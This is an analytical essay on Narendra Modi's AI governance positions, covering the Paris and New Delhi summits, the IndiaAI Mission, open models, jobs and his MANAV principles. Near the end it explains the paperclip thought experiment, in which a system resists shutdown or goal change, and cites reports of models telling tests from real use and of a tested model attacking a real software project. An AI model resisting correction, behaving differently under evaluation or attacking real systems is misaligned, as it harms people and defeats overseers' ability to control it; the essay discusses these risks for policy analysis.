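# Narendra Modi on AI governance, from the Paris summit to New Delhi

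## The global AI summits and Modi's part in Paris

Narendra Modi, Prime Minister of India since 2014, is prominent in debates on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and international agreements through which governments try to steer artificial intelligence. He argues that governing AI means spreading access to it as well as limiting its dangers, and that humans must keep control of it. He presents India as speaking for the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. His main platforms have been the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, which he co-chaired with President Emmanuel Macron of France, and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, which India hosted.

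### From safety to action to impact

Both meetings belong to a series that began in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to discuss catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI systems. Britain capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, mostly those with advanced AI industries, and the final declaration had 29 signatories, according to Laura Caroli in *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. South Korea and Britain co-chaired the next meeting, in Seoul in May 2024, where a group of AI companies made voluntary safety commitments and the declaration had only 11 signatories, including the European Union.

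France then replaced "safety" with "action" in the title. Caroli writes that the French meant "action" as adoption, and that Macron wanted a summit about optimism and opportunity, with investment, culture, energy and inclusion on the agenda. India changed the word again, to "impact". *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, published by MP-IDSA, a defence-policy institute in New Delhi, presents this as a move from declarations to implementation and notes that India was the first Global South country to host. Switzerland is to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

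The guest list changed along with the summits' titles. Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, including many governments with no leading AI company of their own. For these governments, the price and availability of AI are more pressing than the behaviour of systems being built in California. Caroli notes that the broader attendance also made consensus much harder to reach.

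### Why Macron wanted India as co-chair

The French minister Clara Chappaz told reporters on 15 January 2025 that France would co-chair the summit with India, according to the Agence France-Presse report in Firstpost's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025). Macron had already told French ambassadors that he wanted "a dialogue with all the powers", naming India, the United States, China and the Gulf states, according to NewsDrum's *PM Modi to visit France in February*.

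Around the time of the summit, Macron gave two further reasons for choosing India as co-chair, one about shared values and one strategic. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, his speech closing the first day, Macron (2025) said that France had wanted India to preside with it because he and Modi both believed in AI at the service of humanity. *A ‘Third Way’ in AI Innovation Says French President* (Brown, 2025) quotes an interview in which he said that France and India did not want to rely solely on American and Chinese models, and praised India as a "training superpower" that trains more than a million engineers a year. The strategic reason probably explains more of the choice, since almost any co-chair would have agreed that AI should serve humanity.

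France and India also had diplomatic ties to build on. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists a 25-year strategic partnership, a 2023 memorandum on digital cooperation that covers AI and high-performance computing, and India's place in groups such as the G20 and BRICS. She adds that critics of the Bletchley Park summit had called its inclusion of the Global South symbolic at best. Having India co-chair the Paris summit was an obvious way to answer that criticism.

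### What the co-chair did

Officials did much of India's work before the summit. Writing as French ambassador to India, Mathou (2025) describes joint work in five groups in *‘India-France will harness AI’s potential for global good’*. The groups covered public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Abhishek Singh of India's electronics and IT ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry co-chaired the governance group. Singh and Verdier write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations over seven months. Its task was to find points of consensus and to map what AI governance needs, from technical standards to safety frameworks.

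Modi attended the last two days of the summit. According to PMIndia, his office's website, he went to a dinner at the Élysée Palace on 10 February and gave an opening address to the plenary the next day at Macron's invitation, arguing for wide access to AI and shared standards. USISPF's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a briefing from a US–India business forum, lists among the attendees US Vice President JD Vance, Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, German Chancellor Olaf Scholz, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google. Lokmat Times' *French President backs PM Modi on fair access to AI* (2025) reported that Macron also spoke about access in his plenary remarks and mentioned Modi by name.

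Modi also gave closing remarks of about a hundred words. In the official English text, *PM Modi's Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit* (Modi, 2025), he welcomes two new bodies, makes one demand and makes one offer.

Modi called the new bodies the "AI Foundation" and the "Council for Sustainable AI". The first is Current AI, which Macron launched with $400 million to fund public-interest AI, meaning datasets, tools and infrastructure that anyone may use. The second is the Coalition for Sustainable AI, in which France and two United Nations agencies work with companies and other governments on AI's environmental costs. India was a founding member of Current AI, but Modi spoke as if both projects were France's, congratulating the country and "my dear friend President Macron" and promising India's full support.

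Modi wanted the Global Partnership on AI to become "truly global in nature" and "more inclusive of the Global South and its priorities, concerns and needs". Canada and France led the creation of the partnership in June 2020 to promote responsible uses of AI, and its secretariat is at the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich economies. His complaint has some force, as MP-IDSA's *PM Modi at AI Summit 2025* puts the membership at the European Union and a little over 28 countries, a fraction of the number represented in Paris. India also had standing to complain as a founding member that hosted the partnership's summit in December 2023. But Modi proposed no specific changes, such as new members, voting rules or money.

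Modi said India "would be happy to host the next Summit". His office's summary of the day reported this offer as an announcement that India would host. France confirmed it on 12 February, welcoming India's hosting in a joint statement published by the Embassy of India, Paris (2025).

### The Statement, and the two governments that refused it

The summit's main product was a short, non-binding text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. In the version that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the signatories affirm six priorities:

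- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides
- keeping AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- helping innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration
- encouraging uses of AI that are good for workers and labour markets
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- coordinating international governance

Fewer concrete measures follow. The founding members launched the public-interest platform that became Current AI. The signatories welcomed an observatory of AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also reaffirmed plans, already agreed at the United Nations, for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. One brief paragraph covers safety. In it, the governments commend the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made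 there, and promise to keep working on transparency and on the risks to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see.

Fifty-eight countries, including India and China, signed the statement, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. Other totals circulate, partly because the list in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), issued on the day, includes Estonia twice and omits Cambodia.

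The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Statement. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British government spokesperson said that London agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder questions of national security. Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House of Lords, repeated this almost word for word five months later and added that Britain had signed separate summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied following Washington's lead. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The Statement's limit to civil uses of AI may not explain the objection about security, since the earlier summits, which Britain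 had led, had the same limit, according to a footnote in the Élysée's copy.

Davies (2025) noted in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, for Euronews, that Washington never specified exactly why it declined. Caroli reports that US officials objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. If so, the American objections had almost nothing in common with those of Britain, which wanted the text to say more on governance and security.

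Modi told the closing session that the day had shown "unity in vision and unity in purpose across stakeholders". The remark was polite but inaccurate, since two of the leading AI powers refused to sign the summit's declaration.

### Vance on one side, the safety researchers on the other

Vance (2025) gave the American view from the same stage. In *Remarks*, he thanked Modi for co-hosting and said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, the subject of an earlier conference. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and attacked the European Union's rules on online content and data protection. He wanted international regimes that foster AI development rather than strangle it.

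Vance also said he appreciated Modi's point about jobs. Both men treated AI as an opportunity first and doubted that it would simply abolish work, though Modi also called for retraining, while Vance said AI would "never replace human beings". They differed on who should hold the technology. Vance promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips, and invited other countries to be customers and partners. According to his office, Modi called for "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards" and for access for all, especially the Global South. Under Vance's plan, a country such as India could buy very good AI but would have little say over the terms, which is the dependence Macron's "third way" was meant to avoid.

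Critics on the other side complained that Paris had neglected serious dangers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". In the statement that Davies quotes, he asked for more urgency about AI's risks, the coming economic transition, and keeping democracies in the lead. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, said that the declaration was weak and failed to address security threats, and that this weakness had led countries not to sign. His institute had urged governments to reject the text. Tegmark's explanation is consistent with Britain's public statements but not with the reported American objections.

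The Paris summit also disappointed critics who did not complain that Modi and Macron had changed the subject. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, thought the text inadequate on harms already happening. He also wanted more discussion of fair trade terms and computing access for smaller countries, which is close to Modi's own agenda. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, writing from Oxford in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats but still called the meeting a missed opportunity.

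The safety complaint is partly fair as applied to Modi. He said in his opening address that risks needed to be dealt with, but he did not mention them in his closing remarks, where he chose what to carry forward.

### How much of the text was his

Very little of the Statement can be traced to Modi personally, mainly because of the timing. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that the EU's member states finished voting to endorse the Statement at 19:09 on 6 February, with every delegation in favour. The next day the Council circulated the text "to be adopted" in Paris, with only a minor change to its title. Modi's visit to France began on 10 February. His two speeches are unlikely to have changed a text that 27 of the eventual signatories had already approved.

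The Statement also omits Modi's closing requests. Its long list of existing initiatives, from the G7 to the African Union's AI strategy, does not include the Global Partnership on AI, though the partnership signed the Statement as an organisation. The governments look forward to events in Kigali, Thailand and elsewhere, but do not mention a summit in India. They also never use the phrase "Global South", writing instead of "developing countries".

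India plausibly influenced the Statement through its officials, but that influence is hard to measure. The Statement puts access first among its priorities and favours open models and help for developing countries, all of which Modi supports. However, France had its own reasons for wanting these things, and the signatories cite United Nations texts that address similar issues. Ray concludes that the summit showed countries of the Global South to be "architects" of the emerging AI order. That is a fair description of a seven-month working group with an Indian co-chair, but it overstates the Prime Minister's role during his two days in Paris. Sinha (2025), in *India Will Host the Next Global AI Summit*, also credits India with an active part in the working groups, but calls Modi's opening speech "mundane" and describes such gatherings as prestige projects for his government.

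Modi's clearest gain from Paris was the chance to host the next summit. The gain was limited, because some European officials told CSIS they were thinking of asking for the series to end, given how little Paris had produced. Still, hosting would give India far more control over the agenda than co-chairing in Paris had. Sinha expected India to use that control to keep attention on innovation, investment and access, and away from its own light regulation of uses such as facial recognition.

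## His case for wide access to AI

Modi made his fullest argument for access in his opening address at the Paris summit. He began with an example of bias. He said an AI app can explain a medical report in plain language, but if asked to draw someone writing with their left hand, it will most likely draw a right-handed writer because right-handers dominate the training data.

In the English text on PMIndia, Modi goes on to argue that AI spreads fast and across borders, so countries need common standards to deal with its dangers. But he says governance is "not just about managing risks and rivalries". Governments, in his view, must also promote innovation, use it for the global good and ensure access, above all in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. He implies, without saying so, that rules dealing only with risk leave most people out. A safety standard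 for advanced models may protect a farmer from some harms without giving her a model that understands her language.

By June 2026, Modi had a stronger case for treating access to AI as a question of governance. Jacob (2026) notes in *Technology can lead to progress only when it is democratized* that the United States had recently restricted foreign nationals' use of some cutting-edge models. A government that decides who may use a model is plainly governing access. This gave Modi a better answer to a sceptic who accepts the rest of his case but says that access is a matter for aid budgets and industrial policy, and that including it overloads governance talks that already struggle to agree on safety.

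That month Modi told a G7 session, in remarks published on PMIndia, that "Democratic nations should have access to such AI models" to defend their critical infrastructure. This is narrower than his request in Paris, since some countries of the Global South are not democracies. It also fits poorly with the reason he gave, that no country is secure in cyberspace unless all are.

Modi's proposed remedy is "democratising" AI, which means making computing power, data, models and skills available and affordable to all countries and people. In Paris he proposed pooling resources and talent and building open-source systems, whose code, and often trained weights, anyone may download, inspect and adapt. He also called for data sets "free from biases" and technology rooted in local ecosystems.

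No dataset is free of bias, and Modi stated the aim more usefully a year later in an interview with the news agency ANI, published by PMIndia as *India should be among the top three AI superpowers globally* (2026). He said that a system trained mainly on English or urban data may work badly for rural users and speakers of regional languages, and he welcomed efforts to build more varied Indian datasets.

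He returned to the theme on 18 June 2026 at VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris. "Technology can lead to progress, only when it is democratized," he said, adding that for India AI means "All Inclusive" (PMIndia, *PM’s address during VivaTech 2026 in Paris*, 2026). The speech mostly listed Indian successes and invited investment, and added little to the argument.

### Aadhaar and UPI as the model

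Modi cites India's digital public infrastructure as evidence that a poor country can spread technology cheaply. This infrastructure consists of shared, state-backed systems on which others can build services. Aadhaar is a national identity scheme that holds biometric and personal details. Banks and ministries can check a person's identity against it instead of building their own systems. UPI connects banks and payment apps, so a customer of one can instantly pay a customer of another. Modi said at VivaTech that half the world's real-time digital transactions now happen in India because of UPI.

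He told ANI that other countries could copy two principles behind these systems. India built them as a public good with an open architecture, and designed them from the start for 1.4 billion people of every income, language and level of literacy. AI would be a further layer, helping officials target welfare, catch fraud and repair infrastructure before it fails.

His favourite example is Sarlaben, an assistant for dairy farmers run by Amul, a cooperative based in Gujarat. It advises women in their own language on the health and productivity of their cattle. In the ANI interview, Modi said it reaches 3.6 million women across thousands of villages. Amul can spread the cost of one system over its whole membership, so a farmer with a sick cow does not need to read English or pay for computing power. The example shows how access could work but is weak evidence of benefit, because Modi gave no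 figures for how often the women use the assistant or whether their herds do better.

Some critics doubt the model itself. Mishra (2026), in *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, reports complaints that Aadhaar has kept people without an Aadhaar identity from getting food subsidies. This matters for Modi's plan because an AI system that targets welfare through Aadhaar would miss the same people. Mishra also points out that Google and Walmart lead the UPI market. This is a weaker objection to access, since Indians can use UPI whichever company runs the app, but it does show that a public system can leave foreign companies in a strong position.

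### What the IndiaAI Mission has delivered

The IndiaAI Mission is Modi's attempt to widen access to AI in India. His cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹104 billion over five years. Under its computing scheme, companies bid to supply graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, and the government subsidises their use by start-ups and researchers.

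According to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), the average winning bid after three rounds was nearly ₹115 per GPU hour. Users pay ₹65, less than one US dollar, according to a February 2026 note from PIB, the government's press office. A start-up that runs 100 GPUs day and night for 30 days uses 72,000 GPU hours, which would cost about ₹4.7 million at the subsidised rate and ₹8.3 million at the average bid.

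Modi told the leaders' plenary in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 that 38,000 GPUs were already available and 24,000 more would be within six months, according to PMIndia's official summary, *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). According to the same summary, AIKosh, a national platform, has shared more than 7,500 datasets and 270 AI models.

The additional GPUs very probably did not arrive on time. Two days before Modi spoke, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, had promised 20,000 within weeks, according to PIB's *India’s AI Moment* (2026). The later record is as follows:

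- On 25 March the total was 38,231, according to *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026).
- In the fourth tender, nine companies passed the technical stage, but bidders worried about rising costs and short contracts, as *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender* reports.
- On 4 August, two weeks before Modi's deadline, Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, still put the total at just over 38,000.
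- On 12 October an official told Business Standard that "we will onboard 10,000 new GPUs" in the latest round, which is under half of what Modi promised.

The undated trade report *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation* puts the total at 62,000. That equals the old total plus the promised addition, so the report probably repeats the announcement.

The delay may have done little harm, because Indian developers do not seem to be using all the chips they have. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard, explaining why the government would probably encourage suppliers to sell computing time abroad. In July, Vaishnaw told Parliament that the mission had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, according to *IndiaAI Mission* (ANI, 2026). The whole pool could supply that many hours in about ten days of continuous use.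 The figure is so low that it may leave out some large allocations, but it is consistent with the official's complaint. AIKosh also seems to be little used. PIB counted 26,000 downloads by December 2025, or about three for each dataset and model listed two months later.

Sahdev thinks the government is spending on the wrong thing. More than 40% of the mission's budget subsidises computing, which gets cheaper every year without India's help, while good data in India's many languages remains scarce. The low uptake supports his view. But a start-up that wants to train a model now can't wait for cheaper chips in 2030, and the mission is supporting 20 proposals for Indian models. Of the four shortages that Modi named in Paris, India seems to have made most progress on computing power, so talent and data are more urgent problems for India, though poorer countries may still lack all four.

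### Sharing AI while trying to lead in it

Modi told the New Delhi summit that India wants AI to be a "Global Common Good", whereas some countries and companies see it as a "strategic asset" to develop in secret, according to the English text of his address published by PMIndia. Yet two days earlier he had told ANI that India should be among the top three AI superpowers, with start-ups worth hundreds of billions and models in use worldwide. In October he told a science conference that India must "lead the world" in creating new technologies, according to The New Indian Express's *India must embrace future technologies, lead world in creating them* (2026).

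These aims are partly compatible. A country can lead by making things that others adopt, as India is trying to do with UPI, which now works at the Eiffel Tower. Companies can make money from services built around free software. But investors may not value a company in the hundreds of billions if it gives its best models away.

Data sovereignty, the principle that a country or person keeps rights over the data they produce, is harder to reconcile with a common good. Modi includes it in MANAV, his five principles for AI. Pooling data works only if the owners contribute, and owners with strong rights may refuse or charge. Mishra cites an Indian government working paper under which AI companies would pay royalties for training on copyrighted Indian material. If every country did this, Google could afford the royalties more easily than a start-up in Nairobi or Pune. Modi's answer, according to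 the plenary summary, is a "trusted global data framework". It could set fair terms for sharing, but the summary has no detail on who would run it or what poorer developers would pay.

Mishra sees a further contradiction in India's conduct at the summit, where it courted investment from large American technology companies and signed Pax Silica, a US-led declaration aimed at China's hold on critical minerals. This is a fair objection to Modi's talk of sovereignty, but it is less damaging to his case for access, since foreign investment may be the quickest way to get computing power.

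### Dependence on foreign chips and models

The GPUs in India's shared pool come from American companies. Of the 18,693 that the government approved in the first round, 12,896 were Nvidia H100s, according to Business Standard. A ministry statement on Digital India acknowledges that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". The Tribune's *India’s AI ambition faces structural limits* credits India with strong applications and a serious effort to expand its computing pool, but concludes that "Application strength built on externally controlled compute remains a form of dependence". Modi likes to cite a Stanford index that ranked India third in AI in 2025. He has said the ranking reflected research, talent and the economy, and a country can do well on all three while buying its chips abroad.

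The usual reply is that almost every country depends on others for AI. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (Brookings, 2026) summarises a report by the Washington think tank and a European partner. The report found that most countries cannot realistically build every layer of AI themselves. It recommends "managed interdependence", which means identifying dependencies, fixing those that can be fixed, and using several suppliers and common standards. It praises India for concentrating on public services and its 22 languages instead of trying to build everything.

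This argument is convincing about cost but less so about risk. Buying from Nvidia, AMD and Intel protects India from one company's prices, but not from a US government decision that binds all three. The restrictions on foreign users in 2026 made such a decision easier to imagine. Indian models would help somewhat. The mission supports several, including two from Sarvam AI with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size. If chip supplies stopped, India could keep services running with its own models on chips already in the country, although it would gradually fall behind.

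### Open models that nobody can recall

Modi also presents open-source AI as a safety measure. He said in New Delhi that when developers share their code, "millions of young minds can make them safer and better".

This argument works well for ordinary software, where outsiders find a flaw, the developers fix it and users install the update. It is weaker for AI models, because a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, cannot take them back. However many well-meaning programmers improve the next version, someone who wants to misuse the model can keep the old copy and train away its refusals.

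Modi's side has two replies. Outsiders can study an open model without a company's permission, so they may find dangers that the company missed or kept quiet about. And because nobody can recall an open model, no foreign government can switch it off, which is an advantage for a country in India's position. Both replies are strong for models of modest ability, such as one that answers questions about cattle. They are weaker for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, because the harm done by one bad user may outweigh the benefits to many good ones. Modi may see this difference, since when he spoke to the G7 about frontier models and cybersecurity, he asked for democratic nations to have access but did not ask for the models to be open to everyone.

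### Does work disappear?

In Paris, Modi called job losses AI's "most feared disruption" but said that "history has shown that work does not disappear due to technology". He argued that the nature of work changes and new kinds of jobs appear, so governments must invest in training. He repeated this almost word for word to ANI in February 2026, adding, "Preparation is the best antidote to fear".

Modi's appeal to history fits poorly with the rest of his Paris speech, in which he had just said that AI is "very different from other technology milestones in human history". If that is true, past technologies are a less reliable guide to how AI will affect work.

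On 21 November 2026, Modi told a convocation for vocational trainees in Lucknow, "No one can take away the livelihood of a person who possesses skills," as quoted in The New Indian Express' *No one can take away livelihood of skilled people* (2026). IANS's *Skills, not AI, will secure livelihoods* (2026) has a slightly different translation with the same meaning. His claim in Paris was about work as a whole, but this was a promise to each skilled worker, which is much harder to keep.

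Recent evidence from richer countries fits the Paris claim better. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. So work has not disappeared, but some young people, many of them presumably skilled, seem to be finding it harder to get hired. The Lucknow promise is more believable for electricians and mechanics trained at India's industrial training institutes than for new graduates who write software.

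India has a great many such graduates. The Tribune describes entry-level coding, testing and administrative work as the base of the country's IT industry, and says generative AI is now changing that work. Modi told ANI that AI is transforming the industry without replacing it, and cited projections that it could reach $400 billion by 2030. Vaishnaw put its current revenue at $300 billion and its workforce at 6 million. These figures don't show whether companies will hire more graduates. Revenue can grow without new jobs if each worker produces more, and a company can keep its experienced staff while recruiting fewer beginners, as the French data suggest some employers have done.

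The government's evidence on training has a similar gap. A July 2026 note from PIB cites a rise in "employability" from 46% in 2020 to 56.4% in 2026, and Vaishnaw told Parliament that more than 2.65 million people had completed the YUVA AI for All programme. Both figures concern how ready people are for work, not whether companies will hire them. Figures for graduate recruitment in IT services would be a better test of Modi's claim.

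## What he says about the risks of AI

Modi was more alarmed about AI in December 2023 than in any of his later summit speeches. He was opening the Global Partnership on AI's summit in New Delhi, about six weeks after the Bletchley Park meeting. He said AI could be the century's most significant tool of development, but could also "play the greatest role in destroying the 21st century". In PMIndia's English text of the speech, *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (2023), he warns of cyberattacks, data theft, terrorists with AI-equipped weapons, and deepfakes (AI-made images or recordings that pass for real people or events). He asked for a global framework, including "protocols for testing and deployment of high-risk or frontier AI tools", and wanted it finished within a set time.

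By February 2026 his tone had changed. In his New Delhi address, published on PMIndia, he divided the world into people who see fear in AI and people who see fortune in it, and put India in the second group. He still warned of the risks, comparing AI to nuclear power, which can destroy as well as help. But he was now hosting a summit where India was courting investors, which gave him an obvious reason to emphasize the fortune.

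### The dangers he names and his remedies

Modi opened his Paris speech with an example of bias in which an AI app, asked to draw someone writing with their left hand, will most likely draw a right-hander. He called for unbiased datasets in that speech, and in New Delhi for balanced and reliable data, according to the official summary of his plenary remarks on PMIndia. This remedy is incomplete because roughly nine people in ten are right-handed, so a perfectly representative set of photographs would still show mostly right-handers. The app's fault is that it follows the common pattern over an explicit request. Developers can correct this by adding extra pictures of left-handers or by training the model to follow the request, and then testing whether it does. The same applies to the biases of gender, language and class that Modi mentioned to ANI, since without such tests nobody will notice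 when a system that scores well on average fails a minority.

He is most specific about deepfakes. In 2023 he asked whether developers could add a "software watermark" to AI products. In New Delhi he compared the idea to nutrition labels on food and said digital content should carry "authenticity labels". In *Shaping a Human-Centric Future for AI* (Modi, 2026), a signed article published after the summit, he urges countries to agree on shared standards for watermarking and source verification. A watermark is a signal hidden in the image or sound itself, while source verification usually relies on an attached record of how the file was made.

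Watermarks and attached records work well for people who want to be honest, such as a news agency or an advertiser. A fraudster will choose a tool that adds no watermark, or take a screenshot, which doesn't copy the attached record. Open-source AI, which Modi supports, makes fakes harder to label reliably, because anyone who can adapt a model's code can delete the part that adds the watermark. Viewers who get used to labels may also trust an unlabelled fake more than they should.

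Modi's remedies for the other dangers are less developed. He wants AI to be "child-safe and family-guided", like a school syllabus. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026, he warned that AI could expose children to misinformation, deepfakes and exploitation, and said the outcome would depend on values, design choices and governance. He did not propose an age limit or a specific duty for companies. He also wants strict prohibitions to counter crime and terrorism, but since terrorists already break the law, a prohibition would do more if it applied to developers, who can check before release whether a model helps people build weapons. His 2023 testing protocols would have covered such checks.

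Modi said in Paris that AI's "high energy intensity" needed attention. He called for green power and for models that are efficient in size and data use, and pointed out that the human brain uses less power than most lightbulbs. A year later in New Delhi, he mentioned energy only when listing India's energy capacity among the reasons to build AI there.

### MANAV, letter by letter

Modi presented MANAV in New Delhi as India's vision for AI. The name is the Hindi word for "human", and each letter stands for a principle with a one-line explanation:

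- **M, Moral and Ethical Systems.** AI must be built on ethical guidelines. This is only an aim, since he did not say which guidelines or who writes them.
- **A, Accountable Governance.** This means "transparent rules and robust oversight". Anyone can check whether a government has published its rules. Whether oversight is robust is a matter of opinion until someone sets a standard.
- **N, National Sovereignty.** "Data belongs to those who generate it." A court could apply this if the owner were clear, but the official versions differ.
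- **A, Accessible and Inclusive.** AI must be "not a monopoly, but a multiplier". Regulators can measure market shares and prices, but he gave no threshold.
- **V, Valid and Legitimate.** AI must be lawful and verifiable. Lawfulness is the easiest part of MANAV to check, because courts decide such questions every day. He did not say what people should be able to verify, which could be a video's origin, a model's answers or a company's safety claims.

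The different wordings of N affect who gets the right to data. In the official summary of the address, data belongs to "its rightful owner" (PMIndia, 2026), while in his signed article Modi asks for respect for "national rights over data". Under the first wording, the data a dairy farmer generates about her cows is hers. Under "rightful owner", it depends on the law, and under "national rights", her government may have the stronger claim.

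Modi told the G7 that MANAV "guides all of India's efforts in the field of AI". But India published its governance guidelines in November 2025, three months before he announced MANAV, so MANAV cannot have guided them.

### The global compact, from Johannesburg to Evian

Modi called for a "global compact on AI" at the G20 summit in Johannesburg on 23 November 2025. In the English text on PMIndia, he names four terms:

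- effective human oversight
- safety by design, which means that developers build in safeguards from the start
- transparency
- strict prohibitions on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism

He added that systems affecting human life, security or public trust must be auditable, and that humans must keep final responsibility for decisions. He was speaking in Hindi, and a note in the Embassy of India in Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G20 Summit* (2025) calls the translation approximate, so the exact wording is only a rough guide to what he said. He presumably meant to ban only harmful deepfakes, since a ban on all deepfakes would leave little need for his authenticity labels.

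Modi repeated the four terms almost word for word to ANI in February 2026, and compared the compact to the global norms that keep aviation and shipping safe. At Evian on 17 June, he again mentioned safety by design and made the aviation comparison. He also added common standards, testing frameworks and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products. In the text on PMIndia, he does not mention a compact, transparency or prohibited uses. He now treated deepfakes as a subject for cooperation, and mentioned human control only when he endorsed the Pope's message on AI.

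The G7 session was about a "safe, rapid and efficient rollout" of AI, which may explain the change. The Evian version is better in one way, because governments can negotiate a testing standard more easily than a principle. But Modi did not say on any of these three occasions who would inspect AI systems or what would happen to a country that broke the rules. He had also dropped the deadline he wanted in 2023.

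His aviation comparison implies stricter regulation than he has asked for. Regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and investigators publish what they learn from crashes. Under a similar system for AI, companies would need official approval, which India does not require, before releasing a powerful model.

### Paperclips and human command

Modi ended his Paris address by raising the worry that machines might become more intelligent than people. "No one holds the key to our collective future," he answered, "other than us humans." If this is a prediction, it assumes that humans will stay in control, which is what worried people doubt. It makes more sense as a statement about responsibility, which is how he treated it in the next line. Humans are building these systems and must answer for the result, but that doesn't explain how to keep control of a machine that can outthink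 them.

In New Delhi he said that AI should have "the open sky" while humans stay in command. He compared AI to GPS, which suggests a route and leaves the decision to the driver. The comparison fits software that only gives advice, because a driver can ignore GPS and it can't turn the wheel. But an AI agent that writes code, sends messages or moves money carries out the actions itself, and may take thousands of steps while its user is asleep.

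The same day, according to the official summary of the leaders' plenary, Modi cited the "paper clip problem", in which a machine with a single goal could exhaust the world's resources to achieve it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this thought experiment in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In it, engineers build a system far more capable than any human and give it the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system acquires more metal, energy and factories to make more paperclips, and eventually uses up things that people need to live. If its owners try to switch it off or change its goal, it works to stop them, because either would mean fewer paperclips. It doesn't need to hate humans to do this. It may even understand that its makers never wanted this outcome, but that wouldn't change its goal.

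The lesson in the summary is that humans must always determine the direction. But in Bostrom's story, humans did determine the direction when they asked for paperclips. Safety researchers draw two different lessons from the story. The first is that it is very hard to specify a goal that includes everything people care about. The second is that people may not get a second try, because a capable enough system may resist correction. Modi's request that "clear human values" guide AI comes close to the first lesson, but nobody has yet solved the problem of how to get those values into a machine. The second lesson does not appear in the summary.

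So his answer mostly restates the problem. It better answers the political question of whether companies and officials may hand serious decisions to machines and then disclaim responsibility. Requiring a doctor to approve a diagnosis, or an official to approve a welfare refusal, would put human command into practice for many systems in use now, but it would be less effective for a system that could mislead the person approving its work.

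Researchers now also study this risk in real AI systems. About two weeks before Modi spoke, more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the second *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026). They judged that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently but were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously. They also noted that experts disagreed about how likely such an escape was, and found that models could tell tests from real use more often than before, which makes the tests less reliable. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model it was testing had attacked a real software project. It also reported that telling the model the target was real did not make attacks rarer in replays.

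Modi asked at the plenary for a "glass box" instead of a "black box", but this would help only partly. Engineers usually call a model a black box because they can't read its reasoning from the billions of numbers inside it. In the official summary, however, "glass box" means that a platform's safety rules should be visible and verifiable. A company could publish every rule it gives its model without knowing whether the model will follow them, but publication would let outsiders test the model against the rules.

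Modi's best answer to the paperclip problem is probably one he gave in 2023, before he used the paperclip example. He raised testing protocols for frontier systems and asked whether auditors could grade AI tools red, yellow or green according to their capabilities. Such grades would at least identify the systems that need the tightest control before anyone relies on giving them commands. He revived part of this idea at Evian by proposing testing frameworks, but he did not repeat the color grades there or in New Delhi.

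### Guidelines and a safety institute

India's domestic policy puts much less weight on restraint than Modi's 2023 speech did. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) include "Innovation over Restraint" among their seven principles. According to Republic World (2025), the guidelines favour targeted amendments to existing laws, voluntary industry measures at first, and liability that depends on a system's function, its level of risk and how careful the developer was. Officials are to assess risks using "empirical evidence of harm".

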